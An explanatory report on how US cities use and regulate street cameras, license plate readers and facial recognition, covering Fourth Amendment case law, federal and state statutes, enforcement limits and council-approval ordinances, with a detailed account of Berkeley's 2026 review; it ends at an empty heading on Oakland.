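# Rules on public video surveillance and its automated analysis in US cities, and how they are enforced

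## Cameras, analysis software and the layers of law that apply to them

Public video surveillance is the recording of streets, parks and other open places by governments, or by private camera owners who share their footage with them. In American cities, the main user is the police department. Officers once had to watch the video themselves, but software now reads license plates, compares faces with stored photographs, or finds every red truck that passed a corner on a given day.

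No single US law governs public surveillance cameras and the software that analyzes their footage. Some cities require the elected council to vote before the police may put up a camera, while others let the police chief approve it alone. City laws often use the term "surveillance technology" for the devices and software they cover, and the definition of that term determines which cameras and programs the law applies to.

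### What each system records

A fixed street camera produces video with a time and place attached. Some models pan, tilt and zoom under an operator's control. Police can also use cameras they don't own. *Real-Time Crime Centers*, a 2025 brief for police from CJTTEC, a federally sponsored technology testing center, includes traffic cameras among the sources a department can tap. So police can use a camera that a transportation department installed to watch an intersection, with no new equipment purchase.

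An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera with software that records each passing plate in a searchable database. It can be mounted on a light pole or a patrol car. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024), an algorithm finds the plate in the photograph and turns its characters into text. The system stores the text with the date, time and GPS position, and it can add the type and color of the vehicle. It then compares the plate with a hot list, a file of plates that police are looking for, and can alert an officer to a match. Departments commonly import these lists from the FBI, whose national database includes stolen plates and stolen cars. A match alone does not justify an arrest. The officer first has to confirm that the record is accurate and up to date.

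The system also stores the plates of cars that are not on any hot list, and most of the debate is about these records. Once a department links its cameras into a network, police can reconstruct where a car has been over days or weeks (Seets, 2026, *What We Know*, Pew Research Center). An analyst who repeatedly finds the same car near one address can infer that its driver visits regularly.

Software can add license plate reading to existing cameras. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates from 2020 of as little as $50 a camera for the software, compared with $15,000 to $20,000 for a new plate reader. A rule that applied only to new hardware would not cover the cheaper option.

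Private camera owners can help the police in two ways, and Washington, D.C., offers both through a program named CameraConnect DC. Residents can register a doorbell camera, which lets the police know whom to ask for video after a crime but does not give them access to it. Businesses can connect their cameras so that officers can watch live. Flock Safety, the leading vendor of license plate readers, has private customers as well as police departments, and Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops from abusing its license plate cameras* counts this among the gaps in the company's safeguards against police misuse.

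Police can combine all these feeds in a real-time crime center, a unit that brings live video, plate reads and other data together on one platform. StateTech (2026) reports that staff in Norfolk, Virginia, work from a map of the cameras and can open live video from any they have access to. A second program makes the department's scattered records searchable in one place, and officers' body cameras feed in as well. Much of the work in such centers is routine. CJTTEC describes one in Ogden, Utah, that handled about 5,000 requests in 2023, most of them ordinary questions from officers and other agencies. In Modesto, California, staff who knew the camera locations found it faster to switch between separate systems by hand, because the combined platform added six seconds to each adjustment of a view.

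The evidence that these centers help solve crimes is encouraging but limited. In Miami, police were 66% more likely to solve a case with the center's help than a similar case without it. But the center assisted in only 648 of 24,059 violent crimes during the study period, and even careful matching cannot fully rule out that its staff chose cases that were already more likely to be solved.

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces, such as jail photographs, to suggest who the person is. The suggestion may be wrong. After residents raised concerns about false matches, the police in Cobb County, Georgia, wrote a policy barring the software from their crime center.

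The broader term "video analytics" covers software that detects, describes, tracks or searches for people, vehicles or behavior in video, whether or not it identifies faces. If police know that a thief fled in a red truck, for example, an analyst could search for red trucks within a certain period and get a few minutes of clips, instead of going through hours of footage from across the city. Analysts can also search by a person's description. Some products monitor live video and send an alert when they detect a gun.

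### How common the systems are

The companies that sell plate readers do not publish how many they have installed or where, so national figures come mostly from volunteers who map the cameras they spot, as SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) reports more than 137,000 mapped plate readers at the end of August 2026, over 80% of them Flock's. Axios (2026) put the number at about 140,000 in September, with more than 4,000 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston.

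These counts are probably too low. Flock said in August that it had over 120,000 cameras, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), while one volunteer map showed about 110,000 of them that month. The maps also grow whenever a volunteer finds an old camera, so a rising total does not necessarily mean that cities are installing more.

In a federal survey for 2020, nearly 22% of all police departments reported using plate readers, as did every department serving more than a million residents. The overall share is low because the country has many small departments, and the survey is now six years old. In 2013, about 49% of local departments used video to watch public areas and an estimated 17% had plate readers, according to Security Magazine's summary of federal data. Estimates of the number of real-time crime centers range from over 150 agencies to over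 300, depending on the source and its definition of a center. The *Atlas of Surveillance*, a database run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had more than 15,000 entries on police technology in over 6,000 jurisdictions when it was updated in August 2026. Its compilers say these are only a small part of the total.

### Six layers of rules

Six kinds of rule can apply to a single camera. From the top down:

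| Layer | Who makes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal constitution | The framers and later amenders, with courts deciding what the text means | Defendants who ask a judge to exclude evidence; residents who sue |
| Federal statute | Congress | Federal agencies and courts |
| State statute | The state legislature | The attorney general or other state officials; residents, if the statute gives them a private right of action (a right to sue over a violation) |
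| City ordinance | The city council | The council, a city auditor or an inspector general; residents, if the ordinance lets them sue |
| Police policy | The police chief, or a civilian board in some cities | Supervisors and internal investigators, through discipline |
| Vendor contract | The city and the company | The city, which can end the contract; the company, which can lock users out |

A city may set stricter rules than its state, and a police department stricter rules than its city, but a lower layer cannot allow what a higher one forbids. A state can also stop its cities from regulating a subject at all.

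The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, but the courts that had ruled on license plate databases by mid-2025 had generally let police search them without a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025). Legal challenges have continued, and in April 2026 three people in San Jose, California, filed a federal class action over the city's nearly 500 plate readers, according to the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm.

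Congress has passed no law specifically on police use of plate readers, and Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) reports the same for facial recognition. But the FBI issues security rules for agencies that use its criminal justice data, including plate records, and Congress can attach conditions to its grants to local police.

Most of the lawmaking falls to the states, which have proposed far more bills than they have passed. Lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced license plate reader bills in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted one, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader laws this year* (2025). The Arkansas law also covers private use, allowing landowners and businesses to run plate readers if they delete the data after 60 days. In 2026 the proposals grew to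 nearly 100 bills in 35 states, according to Kent State NewsLab's *State lawmakers propose guardrails to limit the sharing of license plate camera data*.

The number of states with a facial recognition law depends on which laws are counted. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, found that 15 states limited police use of the technology at the end of 2024. A year later, the *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, listed 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically on facial recognition. The two state counts more likely differ because of how they define such laws than because states repealed them. A larger figure of 23 states is also cited, but it counts laws on the mass collection of biometric data (faces, eyes and other bodily features) and doesn't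 measure how many states regulate police use.

City councils can choose between two main models of surveillance law. An approval ordinance requires the council to approve a surveillance technology before the police buy or use it. The council bases its vote on an impact report, which sets out the technology's purpose, cost and effects on civil liberties, and a use policy, which contains the binding rules on permitted uses, access, retention, sharing and oversight. Such ordinances tend to allow exigent use, meaning emergency use of a technology that the council has not approved, usually with a duty to report it afterwards. A disclosure law is weaker because it makes the police publish how they use a technology but gives the council no vote.

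Where no statute or ordinance applies, the police department's own policy may be the only public rule, and the next chief can rewrite it. The department enforces it by disciplining officers. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, two officers resigned in August 2026 during an investigation into misuse of license plate readers. One had used the system more than 40 times to track a former domestic partner, Axios reported, citing local coverage.

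The vendor contract settles matters that look technical, such as who owns the data and which features are switched on at delivery. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), wrote that customers own what their cameras capture and conceded that some of the company's contract language had confused the public about this.

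### One clip, six questions

In any city, rules can settle six questions about a clip from a city camera, such as one that shows the red truck driving away from the theft.

1. Who approved the camera? It may have been the council after a public vote, or the police chief, or a shop owner who later linked a private camera to the police platform. An approval can also go stale. If the council approved plain video and the police later add software that reads plates, somebody has to decide whether that needs a new vote.

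2. How long may the city keep the clip? The limit is the retention period, after which the system must delete the footage, usually with an exception for evidence in a case. For plate data the period often starts life as a vendor's default setting. Flock cut its default from 30 days to seven in August 2026, and Langley defended the choice with company data: over 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week. Existing customers keep the periods they already have, so in a city that takes no action the change shortens nothing.

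3. Who may view or share it? A policy can list the permitted users and outside agencies, and a software setting can still let others in. In Mountain View, California, a "statewide lookup" feature had been running unannounced on 29 of the city's 30 plate readers since their deployment, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian oversight body in another city of the same region. Through it, more than 250 California agencies made about 600,000 unauthorized searches over more than a year.

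4. What software may the police run on it? A ban on facial recognition need not stop a search for the truck, or for the driver's jacket. The question arises for plate readers as well as for video, because their photographs sometimes show people, whom facial recognition might then identify.

5. Who checks? The raw material for any check is the access log, the record of who searched a system, when and for what stated reason. Berkeley's police audited their plate reader searches in July 2025 and found that outside agencies had entered the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the federal immigration and border agencies. Flock now sells the checking as part of the product. By the start of 2027 all its police customers must use a tool that looks for abnormal searches and locks the user out until someone has reviewed them, as Fortune (2026) reported. That someone works for the customer, though,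 which in practice means that the department is checking itself. Security Management, a trade magazine, made a similar point: many of the changes will work only if customers actually enforce them.

6. What happens after a breach? Possible answers include discipline, a lawsuit, the loss of evidence in court, and nothing. In Mountain View the police chief shut down all 30 cameras on February 2, 2026, saying he no longer had confidence in the vendor, and three weeks later the council voted unanimously to end the contract. Enough local governments have done likewise since the start of 2025 that the Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a database of them. Ending a contract does not always end the surveillance. Denver cut off Flock in February 2026 and turned to a competitor, Axon, to run its plate readers, with new rules on how long to keep the data and when to share it with federal authorities.

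## Federal limits: the Fourth Amendment and the gaps in national law

The Fourth Amendment limits a street camera only if using it counts as a "search", and most constitutional litigation over public cameras is about whether it does. Police normally need a warrant for a search, and a judge may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. If using the camera is not a search, the amendment does not stop police from recording, storing and looking up footage.

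### Why filming a street is usually not a search

Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about FBI agents who recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth, police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. People on a sidewalk expect passers-by to see them, so an officer who watches them there is not conducting a search. Courts have generally treated cameras on poles the same way.

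In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to tracking. Police had used a beeper, a type of radio transmitter, to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The justices held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another. But they left open whether round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen might call for different principles.

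*United States v. Jones* (2012) reopened the question. Police had attached a GPS device to a suspected drug dealer's Jeep and recorded its movements for 28 days without a valid warrant. All nine justices called this a search, but for different reasons. Five relied on the physical trespass on the car, reasoning that does not apply to a camera that records from a distance. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who was one of those five, and four other justices wrote that long-term GPS tracking invades privacy even without a trespass. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that following a car for a month once took a whole team of officers, so people could fairly assume that the police would hardly ever do it.

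That view won a majority in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had used phone company records to place Timothy Carpenter near a series of store robberies. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements. People carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and stored records let police trace the past movements of someone they did not suspect at the time. Chief Justice John Roberts added that the decision did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras.

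Both sides in a camera case can therefore cite *Carpenter*. Under the mosaic theory, challengers argue that many observations that are lawful on their own can become an unlawful search when software combines them. Cities reply that their cameras are still conventional security cameras, which the Court said it was not calling into question.

### Eighteen months outside one house

In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the federal appeals court in Chicago considered how long police may watch a single place. Without a warrant, federal agents investigating methamphetamine sales in Mattoon, Illinois, put three cameras on utility poles near Travis Tuggle's home. The cameras could pan, tilt and zoom, and agents could view the footage remotely. Over nearly 18 months, the cameras recorded more than 100 suspected drug deliveries, and agents used the footage to get warrants to search houses.

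The court upheld the surveillance. Tuggle had not fenced off his driveway, so anyone on the street could have seen what the cameras recorded. The judges noted that the Supreme Court had never required lower courts to apply the mosaic theory. They also considered the surveillance different in kind from that in *Jones* and *Carpenter*, because the cameras showed who came to one house but not where Tuggle or his visitors went afterwards.

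Judge Joel Flaum, who wrote the opinion, called the length of the recording concerning even if permissible. He pointed out that it lasted about four times as long as the period covered by the phone records in *Carpenter* and 20 times as long as the tracking in *Jones*. He also warned that as cameras spread, people will come to expect less privacy, and a test based on expectations will then protect less of it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

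Not all courts have agreed with *Tuggle*. Two months later, Colorado's highest court held that three months of warrantless pole camera surveillance of a man's fenced property was a search. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Boston split three to three on whether filming a house for eight months was a search. So police may generally watch a street corner, but whether they may watch one home for months without a warrant depends partly on where the home is.

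### Baltimore from the air

Baltimore's aerial program was almost the reverse of the Mattoon cameras, covering nearly everyone in the city in very little detail. In May 2020, planes run by a contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems, began photographing about 90% of the city once a second in daylight. Each person appeared as a dot. When a shooting or armed robbery happened, analysts could follow the dots to and from the scene, then use street cameras and license plate readers to identify the people. The contractor kept the images for 45 days, or longer if they became part of a case.

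A community group, Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, and two activists sued before the flights began. They lost in the trial court and before a three-judge appeals panel. In June 2021 the full federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, Maryland and three other states, reversed those decisions 8 to 7.

The city's best argument was that its planes did not fly at night, which left gaps in the record and kept an analyst from following one dot from one day to the next. Chief Judge Roger Gregory answered that people start and end most days at the same address, so a few tracks can be enough to identify someone. He concluded that looking at the stored images was a search, because they let police deduce information from the whole of a person's movements, and that running the program without warrants was unlawful. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, considered the program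 a tool for short-term tracking in serious cases and thought a city with so many killings should be allowed to try it.

The planes recorded only outdoor activity in public view. The ruling therefore means that movement in public can be private, at least in the Fourth Circuit's five states.

### Norfolk's plate readers

Two area residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued Norfolk, Virginia, in October 2024 over its network of license plate readers. Norfolk is also in the Fourth Circuit, and the case raises the question of whether such a network is more like Baltimore's surveillance planes or Mattoon's pole cameras. *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (Bondank-Harmon, Skorup and Cavedon, 2026), a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes nearly 200 Flock readers in 75 clusters. The number of clusters probably matters more than the number of cameras, since several cameras in one spot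 add little to a record of someone's movements. The system had logged Schmidt's car 526 times in about four and a half months, or roughly four times a day.

Judge Mark Davis let the case go forward in February 2025, relying on *Carpenter* and the Baltimore decision. After the two sides exchanged evidence, he ruled for the city on January 27, 2026. His opinion, *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), addresses whether the residents were entitled to sue and whether the cameras are constitutional. Norfolk won on the constitutional question because its cameras do not capture the whole of people's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), an argument submitted by an outside group with an interest in the case. The federal government had also filed in support of the city.

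The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit. They filed their *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) on April 13, and several outside groups joined them a week later. One of these, the privacy organization EPIC (2026), argued that police can combine plate records with other data to infer who drivers are and whom they know. The court had issued no reported decision by late November 2026, so Norfolk's win stands for now.

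The appeal will probably depend on how complete a record of someone's movements must be to count as a search. Baltimore's planes did not record at night but captured nearly every outdoor movement during a flight, while Norfolk's license plate readers record a car only as it passes certain points. If Gregory's argument about habits holds, four sightings a day may still reveal where someone works, worships or spends the night. But drivers in Norfolk can avoid being recorded by staying off the monitored roads, and nobody in Baltimore could have avoided the planes by choosing a different route.

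### What *Chatrie* changed

While that appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled on phone location data again. The case began in 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police got a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 meters of the building around that time. They narrowed 19 users down to three, including Okello Chatrie.

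The US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that obtaining even two hours of Chatrie's location data was a search. She left the lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search lawful. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result because he considered the data Chatrie's property. That approach would probably not help drivers, who can hardly claim to own a city's photographs of their cars.

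The basic test still comes from *Katz*, but the length of the tracking now carries different weight. The government had argued that obtaining a few hours of location data is not a search because the data reveal too little. Kagan replied that a short extract is no less intrusive when officers can pick it in hindsight from a database that covers everyone all the time.

This could matter a great deal for plate readers, because judges in those cases have often counted sightings, which is the wrong measure if the reach of the database is what matters. *N.D.Ohio*, a post on the legal blog FourthAmendment.com, quotes an Ohio ruling that lists earlier cases: one involved three locations, another five or six results, and another about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks.

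Kagan also gave cities an argument in defense of plate readers. She said *Knotts* did not settle the case because the beeper had followed a car only on public roads, while a phone goes indoors with its owner. Plate readers also record cars only on public roads. The justices did not decide whether the ruling applies to them, so The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target after Supreme Court reins in* is about right in reporting that some legal scholars think it "could" affect them.

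Two federal trial judges have since reached opposite conclusions. In Oklahoma, Tulsa County deputy Freddie Alaniz looked up a car in Flock's database. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) reports that his only ground for suspicion was the car's California plates, and that he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons without having seen any violation. The search returned a month of data, with more than 50 sightings in several states. In *United States v. Kyle*, decided around the start of October 2026, Judge Sara Hill relied on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* to hold that the search was unlawful and excluded the evidence.

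In November an Alabama defendant asked Judge Bill Lewis to do the same and lost. Lewis described the plate data as a snapshot of a car at one moment on a public road, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). Hill had worried about where the technology was heading, but Lewis said he had to judge the system as it works today, without guessing what Flock might be able to do later.

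Legal commentators also disagree about where the law is heading. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, contends that recent federal and state cases point to the cameras being unconstitutional. Reason looks at all the rulings and finds that state and federal courts have almost uniformly ruled the other way. The day after Hill's decision, for instance, a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's cameras. Both writers may be right, since most of the older rulings came before *Chatrie*. But the Alabama decision, two weeks after Tokson's article, is a reason not to call the recent rulings against the cameras a trend yet.

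Appeals courts will matter more, because their rulings bind the trial judges below them. The appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi sided with police in March 2026, when Judge Jerry Smith (2026) wrote in *United States v. Porter* that using a plate reader to find a suspect's car was not a search. Porter has petitioned the Supreme Court. The appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee has before it a robbery case from the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, *United States of America v. Lawrence Sturdivant*. The trial judge called the case "close and difficult" and let the evidence in, but warned that richer plate data might require a warrant. Crocker (2026), in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*, describes the brief that EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union filed in the appeal on November 9. The Chicago appeals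 court that decided *Tuggle* was also due to consider Illinois' plate readers, as Bilyk (2026) reported in September in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*. If these courts disagree, the Supreme Court will be more likely to take up the issue.

### What federal statutes and grants cover

Even a complete win for the challengers would give drivers only a warrant requirement. It would not set a deadline for deleting footage or require city councils to vote on new cameras. Congress could impose both rules, at least as conditions on federal money, but it has imposed neither. Its older privacy laws largely do not cover city cameras. The Privacy Act of 1974 mainly covers records held by federal agencies. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricts access to state motor vehicle records, which connect a plate to a name, but it lets police use them for their work.

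The federal wiretap law, passed in 1968, is much stricter, but it covers only communications. It generally requires police to get a special court order before secretly recording a private conversation, unless one of the speakers consents. It does not cover silent video. A federal appeals court said so in 1984, in a case about cameras the FBI had hidden in apartments, although it held that the Fourth Amendment still required a warrant there. Adding a microphone to a street camera can therefore trigger the law's detailed rules, criminal penalties and right to sue, while adding software that searches the video for a red truck does not.

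A Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, looks more relevant. It covers criminal intelligence systems shared by several agencies and funded by certain federal grants. An agency may enter information about a person only if it reasonably suspects them of criminal activity. It may not store information about someone's political or religious views unless the information relates directly to a crime. It must review each entry within five years and delete it if it is no longer valid.

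A plate reader network cannot meet that standard, because it records every car that passes. Agencies avoid the problem by not classifying raw plate reads as criminal intelligence. The regulation then applies only if an analyst copies a sighting into an intelligence file on a suspect, so it protects the small number of people in those files more strictly than the millions in the plate reader database.

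The Byrne program, the main federal grant program for local police, has required agencies that buy facial recognition with its money to have a policy protecting privacy and civil rights, but has largely let them decide what the policy says. A stricter rule, in effect since August 2020, bars cities from spending federal grant money on video surveillance equipment from certain Chinese manufacturers, including Hikvision and Dahua, for public safety purposes. That rule addresses spying by a foreign government and does not restrict how American police use the footage. Cities that buy cameras with their own money avoid these grant conditions.

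Members of Congress have introduced and reintroduced two bills that would go further in limiting facial recognition, but neither has become law. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, first introduced in 2020, would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and withheld some police grants from states and cities that did not pass similar limits. The Facial Recognition Act of 2022 was more permissive. It would have let police run a search with a warrant in serious cases but barred them from arresting someone based only on a match.

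### Could Washington cancel the local rules?

With so little federal law, most protection comes from states and cities. Federal politicians have been trying to override state laws on AI, which could affect state surveillance laws because software that reads license plates or searches video fits most definitions of AI.

The broadest federal attempt to block local rules came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. The ban covered "political subdivisions", which include cities, and had no clear exception for rules that a city sets for its own police. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

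President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told White House advisers to draft a national law to replace many of them. But it told them not to propose overriding state laws on several subjects, including "State government procurement and use of AI". The White House's outline for Congress, published in March 2026, kept an exception for a state's own use of AI, such as in law enforcement.

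Neither document states that cities get the same treatment, but they presumably do, since cities get their powers from the state. Case law also helps cities. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to read a federal telecommunications law as interfering between a state and its own cities, because Congress had not clearly said that it did. An ordinance on what a city's police may buy therefore looks fairly safe from the current proposals, more so than a law on which features private companies may sell.

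### Why enforcement comes late and rarely

A defendant can enforce the Fourth Amendment by asking the judge to suppress evidence, or keep it out of the trial. Only people charged with a crime can use this remedy. If an officer looks up a driver's plate out of curiosity, the driver has no trial in which to challenge the search and may never learn of it. Defendants also can't have evidence suppressed on the ground that a search violated someone else's rights.

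Even defendants who prove that a search was illegal often can't get the evidence excluded, because of the good-faith exception. Courts generally admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant or on binding court decisions that later turned out to be wrong. Chatrie's trial judge found that the geofence warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but still admitted the evidence. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case, and Alito, dissenting, put Chatrie's chances of excluding the evidence at "virtually zero".

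The same thing happened to Carpenter. He won in the Supreme Court in 2018, but a year later an appeals court upheld his conviction because the FBI had acted in good faith. In the states where *Porter* is now binding, officers who search plate data without a warrant can argue that they relied on that decision in good faith, so a later Supreme Court ruling against plate readers would probably not undo many convictions there.

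Section 1983, a civil rights statute from 1871, lets people sue local officials and cities for violating the Constitution, even if they have not been charged with a crime. They have to show that the surveillance affected them personally, which is hard when the police hold the records. Officers are usually immune from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. A city has no such immunity, but it is liable only for its own policy or custom, not merely for employing an officer who broke the rules.

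These suits are also slow. The Baltimore plaintiffs went to court before the first flight and won almost eight months after the last one, when the city had ended the contract. The appeals court could still rule only because police had kept some of the images. In Norfolk, the cameras have stayed on through more than two years of litigation. A suit can achieve more if the city settles, as Detroit did over facial recognition, because a settlement can set detailed rules for the police that a judge deciding a Fourth Amendment claim would be unlikely to write.

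## City ordinances that require council approval before police buy cameras

Approval ordinances require a city council vote before the police buy cameras. The council can act this early because the police need money, and in most cases a contract, before they can install anything. Lawsuits usually come later, after the police have switched the camera network on.

Most of these ordinances follow Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which began promoting it to cities with its allies in September 2016. The reason, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*, is that police departments have spent hundreds of millions of dollars in federal anti-terrorism grants on surveillance equipment since September 11, 2001, usually without public debate. A council that controls only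 the city's own budget can easily miss purchases made with federal money.

### The model bill, step by step

The bill defines surveillance technology as devices and software that can collect or analyze information about identifiable people or groups, and exempts things like ordinary office equipment. Boston's version covers license plate readers, video surveillance and software that monitors social media, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. If a city's definition left out software, its council would vote on cameras but not on the programs that search their footage.

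Police need the council's approval to buy equipment, seek a grant, accept equipment as a gift or loan, share a system or its data with another agency, or use an approved technology in a new way. A department with plain video cameras would therefore have to go back to the council before adding software that reads license plates.

To ask for approval, the police publish an impact report and a use policy. The report must cover where they will use the technology and how it could affect particular groups. In Berkeley, California, a use policy must address twelve subjects, according to the City of Berkeley's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Submissions for Community Video Streams and Investigative Software* (2026). The subjects include who may see the data, how long the police keep it, which outside parties may receive it and how audits will work.

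The council then holds a public hearing and votes. Residents can read both documents beforehand and question the proposal at the hearing. Under the model bill, the council may approve a technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the proposal safeguards civil liberties. Council members decide whether a proposal meets this test, so its strictness depends on them. The police must also seek approval for technology they already use, and stop using it if the council does not approve it.

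After approval, the police report every year on how they used the technology, what data they shared, what it cost and what complaints or violations came up. The council can then change the policy or withdraw its approval.

The last part of the bill lets residents sue to stop a violation, even if nobody has charged them with a crime. The version proposed for Atlanta in ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy* would also make the city delete data it collected in violation of the law and restrict the use of that data in court. Some cities add further protections. The *Surveillance Technology and Community Safety Ordinance* of Sebastopol, a small city in California, has sections on emergency acquisitions, secret contracts and whistleblowers. Where residents can't sue, enforcement depends largely on the council, which may be reluctant to admit that a system it approved has gone wrong.

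### How many places have such laws

Santa Clara County, California, passed the first of these laws in June 2016, a few months before the national campaign for them began. Berkeley and Oakland followed in 2018, San Francisco in 2019 and San Diego in 2022. Boston's council passed its ordinance unanimously in 2021, according to the city's *Boston's Use of Surveillance Technology*.

The ACLU of Georgia counts 26 jurisdictions with Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) laws, home to nearly 18 million people, on a page last updated December 3, 2026. That population total probably includes New York City's more than eight million residents, although New York's law gives its council no vote. The count may also omit Anchorage, Alaska, and Quincy, Massachusetts, which passed their laws only in November. The number of ordinances that require council approval could therefore be slightly lower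 or higher than 26.

### Private cameras in Berkeley

In early 2026, Berkeley's police already ran license plate readers through Flock. They wanted to add drones, privately owned cameras and 16 city-owned street cameras to the same platform.

The private-camera program was called Community Video Streams. As in Washington, D.C., owners could either register a camera or connect it to a police dashboard, and they could withdraw at any time. Officers could watch live video only during active incidents, but they could also review recordings for evidence. The police planned to concentrate on business districts such as Telegraph and Downtown. They estimated that the subscription would cost $65,000 a year, although their existing Flock agreement covered the first four years.

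On February 21, the police sent the city's Police Accountability Board two policies and an acquisition report, which is what Berkeley calls an impact report. The board advises the council but cannot block a purchase.

The police had submitted the right documents, but the contents were inadequate. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *BMC 2.99 Compliance Review* (2026) lists ten problems with the private-camera program and a revised policy for the city's own cameras. For example, the ordinance requires a use policy to state how long the police will keep data, why they need it that long, how they will delete it and when they may keep it longer. The private-camera policy stated none of this and only referred to existing rules on evidence.

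The ordinance also requires a summary of other jurisdictions' experience. The police described the experience of Oakland and several others in entirely positive terms, but left out that Oakland's privacy commission had advised against a similar program and that someone had sued the city over its license plate data. The report also did not address whether the cameras would be concentrated in areas with particular demographics, and neither policy explicitly barred officers from using the cameras to monitor protests.

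The board rated only one problem as critical. The old policy had barred police from integrating city cameras with license plate readers or facial recognition. The revision removed that ban and let officers view plate reads and video in the same system. With drones added, police could identify a car by its plate, pull up nearby video and send a drone after the car. As far as the board knew, nobody had assessed what the tools could do together.

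The revised policy also misstated how often the city cameras had to be audited. In July 2025 the council had ordered "biannual" audits, meaning two a year, but the policy called for "biennial" audits, or one every two years. If nobody had noticed, the police would have had to do only a quarter of the audits the council wanted.

The Berkeley Police Accountability Board was also worried about access logs. A new rule required the police chief to tell city leaders within 72 hours of the police discovering that a federal agency had obtained Berkeley's data from Flock. But a department that doesn't read its logs may never discover a breach, and so may never have to report it. In Mountain View, unauthorized searches had gone on for more than a year because no one was reviewing the logs. Berkeley's own 2025 audit had already shown that this risk was real. The board asked for log audits at least once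 a month, with the results sent to the board.

The police gave the board the proposed Flock contract less than 27 hours before members were to discuss it. In that time, members found several terms that were missing from the acquisition reports. Flock could keep anonymized data after the contract ended and use it to develop products. It could also upgrade its platform without the city's consent. Its liability was generally limited to about a year's fees, and the city could leave early only if Flock went out of business or failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days. The board supported the private-camera program with changes but urged the council to delay its vote on the contract.

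### What Berkeley's council did

On May 7 the council sent the private-camera program to its Public Safety Policy Committee without approving it. It also told the city manager to invite competing bids for every part of the technology package, in consultation with the board. Flock, previously the only candidate, could still bid.

The committee met on June 2 and unanimously asked for eleven revisions and clarifications. The police then proposed rules that would be much easier to check. An officer would have to enter an incident number in the log before watching live video, and stop watching when the incident closed. Auditors would examine a sample of log entries twice a year to see whether each search had a valid case number and an authorized user. The police also ruled out audio and promised to disconnect any camera that someone had turned toward a private area.

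The City of Berkeley's list of changes left out some of the board's requests. It included no penalty for a vendor that broke the rules and no explicit ban on monitoring protests. The police department's own accountability office would carry out the audits. The police agreed to ask bidders whether it was feasible to tell owners when officers viewed their cameras, but did not make it a requirement.

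The police also brought the committee a second proposal, for software that searches existing records, including plate reads, police reports, and camera and drone data. They estimated it would cost $75,000 a year. The software does not record anyone, but it went through the same review because the ordinance's definition covers analysis as well as collection. The proposed policy bans facial recognition and any search not tied to a specific case or incident. The police also said they would treat anything AI produces as a lead and would need independent evidence before detaining or charging someone. Bidders would have to identify anything their system could do without a person's approval.

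Both proposals were on the council's agenda for June 30. A yes vote would have accepted the reports and approved the policies, but the police would still have needed the council's permission to sign a contract. Council members could also revise the policies once they knew which vendor had won.

Berkeley's ordinance made the contract terms public and opened a single-vendor deal to competition. But it depended on a volunteer board catching a wrong word in one policy and reading a long contract in about a day. A city without such a board could pass the same ordinance and miss most of these problems.

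### Oakland's privacy commission

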